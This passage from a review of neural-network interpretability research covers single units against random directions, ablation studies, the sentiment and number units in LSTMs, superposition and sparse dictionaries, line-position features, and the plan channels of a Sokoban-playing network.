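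Some of the best recent evidence comes from neuroscience. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) used an image network to predict the responses of regions of the human brain, and synthesised images to maximise the predicted responses. When people in a scanner viewed some of these images, the targeted regions responded reliably. An image that only exploited a quirk of the network would probably have failed, since the brain doesn't share the network's weights.

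*Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) runs the search on a model of brain activity without testing the images on people. For a region known to respond to faces, repeated searches gave face-like images, but the clearest face did not have the highest predicted activation. The paper therefore recommends choosing examples by eye. That is risky when nobody knows the right answer, because researchers will tend to choose images that look like what they expect.

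In November 2026, *From Activation to Intervention* combined, for each feature, real images that activated it strongly or weakly, heat maps of where it was active, and reconstructions of an image with the feature turned up or down. An AI model wrote a description of the feature from these. The description had to pass a version of Borowski's test, in which a model used the description to predict which of two images activated the feature more.

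## Later tests of single units and cells, 2013 to 2026

Zeiler and Fergus made pictures of one feature map at a time, and Karpathy's group coloured text by one cell at a time. Both assumed that it makes sense to examine single units. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues questioned this assumption in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), the same year the deconvnet paper appeared. Fergus was a co-author, as was Erhan, who had worked on activation maximisation in Montreal.

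### Single units and random directions

Researchers often interpreted a unit by collecting the images that activated it most. If φ(x) is the vector of a layer's values for image x, the value of unit i is φ(x)·e_i, where e_i has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. Szegedy's group replaced e_i with a random vector v and collected the images with the highest φ(x)·v. For example, if φ(x) is (4, 0, 3) and v is (0.6, 0.8, 0), then φ(x)·v is 2.4.

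Szegedy and colleagues did this for a network that reads handwritten digits and for the 2012 ImageNet network, using images that neither network was trained on. The top images for a random direction resembled each other about as much as the top images for a single unit. One random direction responded most strongly to digits with a straight stroke at the top or a round one at the bottom. They concluded that the information about meaning lies in the whole space of activations rather than in individual units.

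Many directions could pass this test because a trained network tends to give similar images similar vectors, and similar vectors get similar scores in every direction. If one photograph of a white flower scores highly in some direction, other white flowers probably will too. Similar top images are therefore weak evidence that a unit is special, and this applies to Zeiler and Fergus's blocks of nine as well. But Szegedy's group judged the images by eye and didn't count how many units or directions gave a recognisable theme.

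There is also reason to expect units to be special, because the ReLU acts on each one separately. It turns (3, −3) into (3, 0). If we first rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the same vector becomes (4.24, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (3, −3) again. The result depends on the choice of axes, so training might line up useful features with individual units. The same argument applies to an LSTM, whose gates multiply each cell separately.

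Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, found evidence that this happens. They trained a network with the 2012 design on 2.4 million photographs labelled with 205 types of scene, such as bedroom or bookstore. They then showed crowd workers the 60 image regions that most activated each unit. The workers named a common theme in their own words and marked the regions that didn't fit it. In each layer, around 60 per cent of the units had a theme that fitted at least 75 per cent of their regions. Zeiler and Fergus's descriptions had lacked this kind of independent check, though both cover only strong activations.

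Many units in the last convolutional layer responded to objects, although the training labels named only scenes. The scene network had more of these object detectors than a network of the same design trained to name objects. Objects are useful for recognising scenes. When Zhou and colleagues removed as much as they could from photographs of bedrooms without changing the network's answer, the bed remained in 87 per cent of cases.

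To compare units with random directions, researchers needed a way to count how many of each were interpretable. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) used images in which people had labelled nearly every pixel with objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. For each unit, it marked the regions where the activation was in the top 0.5 per cent of that unit's values. It then divided the overlap between these regions and those labelled as, say, "lamp" by the total area the two cover. If each covers 100 pixels and they share 50, the score is 50/150 = 0.33. A unit counted as a detector if its best score was above 0.04. This threshold is low, since two regions of 100 pixels need to share only eight to pass it.

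The group then rotated the 256 values of the fifth convolutional layer at random, which replaced every unit with a mixture of all the units. Rotation loses no information, because the next layer can undo it and produce the same answers. But the number of different concepts that had a detector fell by 80 per cent. Smaller rotations reduced the number by less. A longer version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), reports a significant reduction in two networks.

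This is better evidence than the 2013 comparison because it counts matches with labelled concepts over a large set of images. Units match these concepts much more often than random directions do. The count doesn't establish that units are the best directions to examine, because other non-random directions might match a concept better. It also misses any pattern that has no label in the collection.

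### Removing units from image classifiers

A unit that detects lamps may still have little effect on the network's answers. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this by setting units to zero. They measured how strongly each unit prefers one class with a selectivity index:

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest).

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average for all the others. A unit that averages 6 for dogs and 2 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.5.

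If a network relied mainly on its selective units, removing them should do the most damage. In a network that reads digits, the correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on small photographs it was −0.428, so removing the more selective feature maps tended to do less damage. The group also found that, as more units were removed, networks that had memorised shuffled labels lost accuracy faster than networks trained on real labels. They suggested that networks that generalise well avoid depending on single units, and that "individually selective units may not be necessary for strong network performance".

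Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that averaging accuracy over all classes hides the damage done by removing a unit. They removed a unit that responded to beds from a network that sorts photographs into 365 types of scene. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. A loss of 23 points in one of 365 equally common classes lowers the average by only 0.06 points. For more than half of the units in the fifth convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points.

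The largest of 365 changes will look impressive even if the changes are mostly noise. As a control, the group removed random directions instead of units, using the same kind of rotation as in *Network Dissection*. The largest drop for any class was smaller than when it removed units, so looking at so many classes does not fully explain the damage from removing a unit.

The two groups agreed about overall accuracy but still disagreed about how well selectivity predicts damage to single classes. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) reports a significant but fairly weak correlation, about 0.22 in magnitude. Some highly selective units were essential for one class, but many were unimportant. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) adds that the damaged class was not always the one the unit preferred. In Zhou's experiments, a classifier given a unit's selectivity for every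 class identified the most damaged class for 38 per cent of units, far more than guessing among the 365 classes would.

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, removed groups of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of another scene classifier. They ranked the units by how much removing each one harmed the network's recognition of ski resorts in the training images, then tested the network on different images. The four highest-ranked units detected snow, mountains, houses and trees.

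| Units left in the layer | Ski resort or not (chance 50%) | All 365 scenes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| Without the top 4 | 64.0% | not given |
| Without the top 20 | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the top 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Across all 365 scenes, removing the 20 most important units for a scene reduced its accuracy to 53.0 per cent on average. The network recognises each scene mainly with a few units, so both sides of the dispute could be right. A small group of units can matter a great deal for one scene even though no single unit matters much overall. A picture of one unit therefore usually shows only part of the evidence the network uses for a class.

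Bau and colleagues ran a similar test on a network that generates pictures of churches. When they removed 20 units associated with trees, the pictures lost more than half of their tree area, and the network drew the parts of buildings that the trees had hidden.

*Selectivity considered harmful* points out that ablation can show whether a trained network uses selective units, but not whether the network needed to learn them. This limit applies to all these studies. Testing whether a network needs to learn selective units requires changing how it is trained. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes experiments in which Leavitt and Morcos did this by adding a term to the loss that discouraged selectivity. Networks with less selectivity were more robust to natural kinds of image corruption.

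### The sentiment unit

The best-known single unit in a recurrent network came from a much larger model than those of 2015. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a 4,096-unit variant of the LSTM on 82 million Amazon product reviews. The model read the text one byte at a time and learned only to predict the next byte. One pass through the reviews took about a month on four graphics cards.

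The group then fed the network labelled reviews and trained a linear classifier on its final cell values to tell positive reviews from negative ones. The classifier gave one unit a very large weight. Using only that unit and a threshold, the group correctly classified 92.30 per cent of IMDB film reviews, compared with 92.88 per cent using all 4,096 units. They inferred that this unit held almost all of the network's information about sentiment.

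The inference doesn't follow from the two scores. Suppose two units both track sentiment equally well. Either one alone would score about as well as the pair, but neither would hold information that the other lacked. To test for such duplicates, one has to delete the unit and see what the rest can do. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, did so with the published network, training a new classifier each time:

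| Values given to the classifier | Short film reviews (SST) | Full film reviews (IMDB) |
|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 units | 91.76% | 92.28% |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87% | 91.77% |
| Only the sentiment unit | 88.52% | 91.46% |

Deleting the sentiment unit made almost no difference. On the short reviews, a classifier trained on 100 random units usually beat the sentiment unit. This shows that a good deal of information about sentiment lies elsewhere in the network, although 100 units have an advantage over one.

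The final cell values also depended heavily on the end of the text. When Donnelly and Roegiest added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every short review, accuracy with all the units fell from 91.76 to 52.17 per cent. Averaging each unit over the whole review avoided this problem but was less accurate on ordinary short reviews. Radford's group had described the sentiment unit as a running estimate of local sentiment, and coloured text in their paper shows it changing within a review, so its value shouldn't be read as the network's estimate for the whole review.

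Donnelly and Roegiest deleted the unit from the classifier's input but left the LSTM itself intact, so their test shows where the sentiment information is, but not what the LSTM uses to write text. Radford and colleagues had fixed the unit at 1 or −1 while the LSTM generated reviews, and the reviews came out mostly positive or mostly negative. The unit therefore influences the network's output, even though it isn't the only place where sentiment can be found. Radford and colleagues published samples rather than a measured success rate, and some of the negative reviews contained positive sentences.

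### Two units for singular and plural

In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) removed units from an LSTM to see whether the network needed them, a test Karpathy's group never ran on their quote cell. The LSTM, which another group had trained on Wikipedia, predicts whole words and has two layers of 650 units.

The test used subject-verb agreement. In "the boy near the cars greets the guy", the verb has to agree with "boy", although the plural "cars" comes just before it. The network passes if it gives "greets" a higher probability than "greet", so random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. Lakretz and colleagues generated 600 sentences for each combination of singular and plural, and tested the network with each of its 1,300 units set to zero in turn.

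In the second layer, removing unit 776 harmed agreement only with plural subjects, and removing unit 988 harmed it only with singular ones.

| Example | Intact network | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boys near the car greet | 92.0% | 48.0% | Little change |
| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2% | Little change | 54.2% |
| The boys near the car kindly greet | 99.2% | 63.7% | Little change |
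| The boy near the cars kindly greets | 91.2% | Little change | 54.0% |

"Little change" means a drop of less than 10 percentage points. Choosing the two most damaging units out of 1,300 would exaggerate a small effect, but it can't easily explain drops of more than 30 points that occur in several sentence types and only with the matching kind of subject. The group also reproduced the main findings in networks trained from other random starting weights.

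On an existing test set of natural sentences, removing the plural unit reduced accuracy from 93.9 to 75.3 per cent, while removing the singular unit had no comparable effect. A test on natural sentences alone would therefore have missed the singular unit. Lakretz and colleagues took this result as a reason to use carefully constructed sentences.

The gates of both units behave much like those of the quotation cell described at the start. The input gate admits the subject's number when the network reads the subject. The forget gate then stays close to 1 until the verb, while the input gate mostly blocks the second noun.

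The gates also need a signal for when the subject's role is over. Lakretz's group looked for units that carry information about sentence structure and found one, unit 1150, whose activity stays high from the subject to the verb and then drops. It has strong positive weights to the forget gates of the two number units and strong negative weights to their input gates, so while it is active, it pushes the number units to keep what they hold and block input from new nouns. The evidence for this mechanism comes from the weights. The group removed the structure-related units together, which harmed agreement in most of the sentences with a second noun, but did not report removing unit 1150 alone.

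In easy sentences such as "the boy greets the guy", no single unit was essential. The network also stores whether the most recent noun is singular or plural, and spreads this information across more units. The group identified ten such units, and removing them together reduced accuracy on the easy sentences more than removing random sets of ten. But these units switch to each new noun, so they give the wrong answer for "the boy near the cars".

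The same might be true of quotations. Near an opening quotation mark, many cells could still carry traces of it, so removing the quote cell might have little effect. A test deep inside a long quotation, where those traces have faded, would be more informative.

### Units with several meanings

Number and sentiment are convenient cases because a single unit tracks each one. Other units respond to several unrelated things. Yosinski's live display had already shown a feature map for dogs' faces that also responded to flowers on a blanket. Multifaceted visualisation makes separate pictures for a unit's different triggers, but if the triggers are unrelated, we still can't tell from the unit's value which one is present.

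One explanation is that a network can represent more features than it has units, provided that few of them occur at the same time. This is called superposition. Suppose a layer has two units and has to represent three features, A, B and C. It can give each one a direction, 120 degrees apart:

| Feature present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

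Neither unit represents a single feature. Unit 1 is equally negative for B and C, so text coloured by its value would look the same for both. But a later layer can easily recover each feature from its direction. For A, it takes the dot product with (1, 0) and applies a ReLU, which gives 1 when A is present and 0 when B or C is. If A and B occur together, the two units have the values (0.5, 0.87), and both features read as 0.5 instead of 1. The more often features occur together, the more of this interference there is.

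In a real network nobody knows the directions in advance. The sparse autoencoders mentioned earlier try to find them by learning a sparse dictionary, which rewrites each activation vector x as a sum:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each dᵢ is the direction of a feature, and fᵢ, which is never negative, is the strength of that feature in the current input. In a common version, training minimises the squared error of the sum plus a penalty on the total of the f values. The penalty keeps most of them at zero.

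This approach is consistent with part of Szegedy's objection, that units need not be the right things to examine, but some directions may still be better than others. The dictionary consists of particular directions chosen to give a short description of each input.

### Ten features for the position in a line

In the coloured text of 2015, Karpathy's group found a single cell that tracked the position in the line. The line-break study by Gurnee and colleagues, first published in October 2025, used a dictionary of 10 million features on Claude 3.5 Haiku and found ten features for line position.

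Each of the ten features is active over a range of positions. One is active between about 35 and 55 characters and another between about 45 and 65. At 50 characters both are active, and their relative strengths indicate the position within the overlap. Later features cover wider ranges. Together, the ten features trace the six-dimensional curve described earlier.

A single number could record the count. But with 150 positions spread evenly between −1 and 1, neighbouring positions would differ by only 0.013, and a little noise would make them impossible to tell apart. A curve that bends through several dimensions can keep neighbours further apart without using larger values.

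The extra dimensions also help the model compare the count with the line width, which it computes from earlier lines. Some attention heads rotate the curve of counts so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width. Such a head attends strongly to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. Several heads do this with different offsets, and together they estimate how many characters remain. The model then compares this estimate with the length of the predicted next word.

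Karpathy's LSTM had an easier task because the lines in its copy of *War and Peace* were all about 70 characters long, so it could learn one threshold instead of working out the width each time. The fixed width might explain why one cell was enough, but a small Transformer in *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, presented in 2026, also learned an ordered curve of counts from text with a fixed line width. Accurate line breaks appeared at the same time as the curve. Removing the directions that hold the count had no effect early in training.

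The LSTM's count may also have been spread over many cells, and the published cell may just have been the easiest one to see. Gurnee's group found that a weighted sum of the activations in an early layer explained 98.5 per cent of the variation in the character count. Colouring text by that sum would have produced a picture very like the one from 2015, and a reader might have concluded that the model stores the count along a single line. The picture would have been accurate, but it would not have shown the curve that the model uses. Testing whether the same was true of the LSTM would require examining its cells together.

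The group saw dozens of features in the dictionary that seemed vaguely related to line breaks, but could not tell how they differed by looking through the passages that activated them. Their roles became clear only when the group tested them on artificial text with known line widths. Still, the group had made little progress without the features, because they did not know which quantities to look for. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* finds similar position features in openly available models and reports that automatically written descriptions often miss their role in counting.

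### A code that no direction can separate

Dictionaries assume that each feature has its own direction. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) describe recurrent networks that violate this assumption. They trained GRUs of various sizes to read up to nine symbols drawn at random from a set of 30 and then repeat them in order. The final hidden state has to contain the whole sequence.

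The smallest networks stored the symbol at each position at a different scale, much as a decimal number stores its digits. For example, we can store the sequence 3, 7, 2 in a single number as 3 + 0.7 + 0.02 = 3.72. To change the second digit from 7 to 5, we add 0.1 × (5 − 7) = −0.2 and get 3.52. If we coloured text by this number, we would see little except the first digit. In the GRUs, each symbol has a vector instead of a digit, and every vector lies in the same space, so no direction belongs to one position alone. Csordás and colleagues compare the layers of such a code to those of an onion.

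They tested this by changing the hidden state as if one or more symbols had been different, then checking whether the network repeated the altered sequence correctly. They tried three descriptions of the code:

| Description of the code | 64 units | 128 units | 256 units | 512 units | 1,024 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate directions for each position | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Separate directions for each pair of neighbours | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
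| A different scale for each position | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

Only the third description works for the smallest networks. In the largest network, groups of units stop updating at different points in the sequence, so individual units hold particular positions and examining them one by one would be informative. But changing the scale also works in that network, so an intervention can succeed even when the description it is based on is not the only correct one.

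This result shows that a search limited to directions can fail completely on a network that performs its task well, as the 64-unit network did by repeating 97 per cent of the test sequences correctly. It isn't evidence that large language models use such codes, because the task is artificial and networks with enough capacity used separate directions.

### Reading a plan from single channels

A network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban turned out to be much easier to interpret. The player pushes boxes onto target squares, and because boxes can't be pulled, one wrong push can make a level impossible. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error. The network is both convolutional and recurrent, and its hidden state consists of 96 grids, called channels, each laid out like the board. Researchers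 can therefore view the hidden state as a set of small pictures, which is impossible with the unordered state of an ordinary LSTM.

Many channels showed planned moves. In a "right" channel, a high value on a square means that a box or the player on that square is going to move right. Some channels cover the next few moves, and others, the long-term channels, cover moves further ahead. If two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel holds the second move until the first is over.

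The group labelled 59 channels as carrying the plan. To test the labels, it erased the values those channels carried over from the previous step but let the network recompute them from the current view of the board. This reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, while doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent. Because the first set is larger, the group also tested random sets of 37 plan channels, and this still reduced the share by 41.3 per cent.

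Editing these channels could also change the network's plan. Editing those for box moves made the network choose a different move in 86.3 per cent of attempts, compared with 82.5 per cent for directions found by a trained probe. For moves of the player alone, the figures were 53.2 and 20.7 per cent. In this network, single channels were therefore at least as effective as the probe's directions.

Because the channels have known meanings, the group could read parts of the weights as rules. Some filters extend a path by one square in its current direction, forwards from a box or backwards from a target. Others let the path turn a corner. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase its last few steps, so another route can replace it. When the group strengthened the path-extending filters by a factor of 1.4, the network solved a 40 × 40 level, although it had trained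 only on 10 × 10 boards.

Taufeeque and colleagues found similar channels and filters in four other networks trained from different starting points. Sokoban may be unusually well suited to this kind of analysis, since its rules are the same on every square and a plan fits naturally onto the board. Even so, 29 of the 96 channels combined two or more directions of movement, and the group could not find a clear pattern in another 21.
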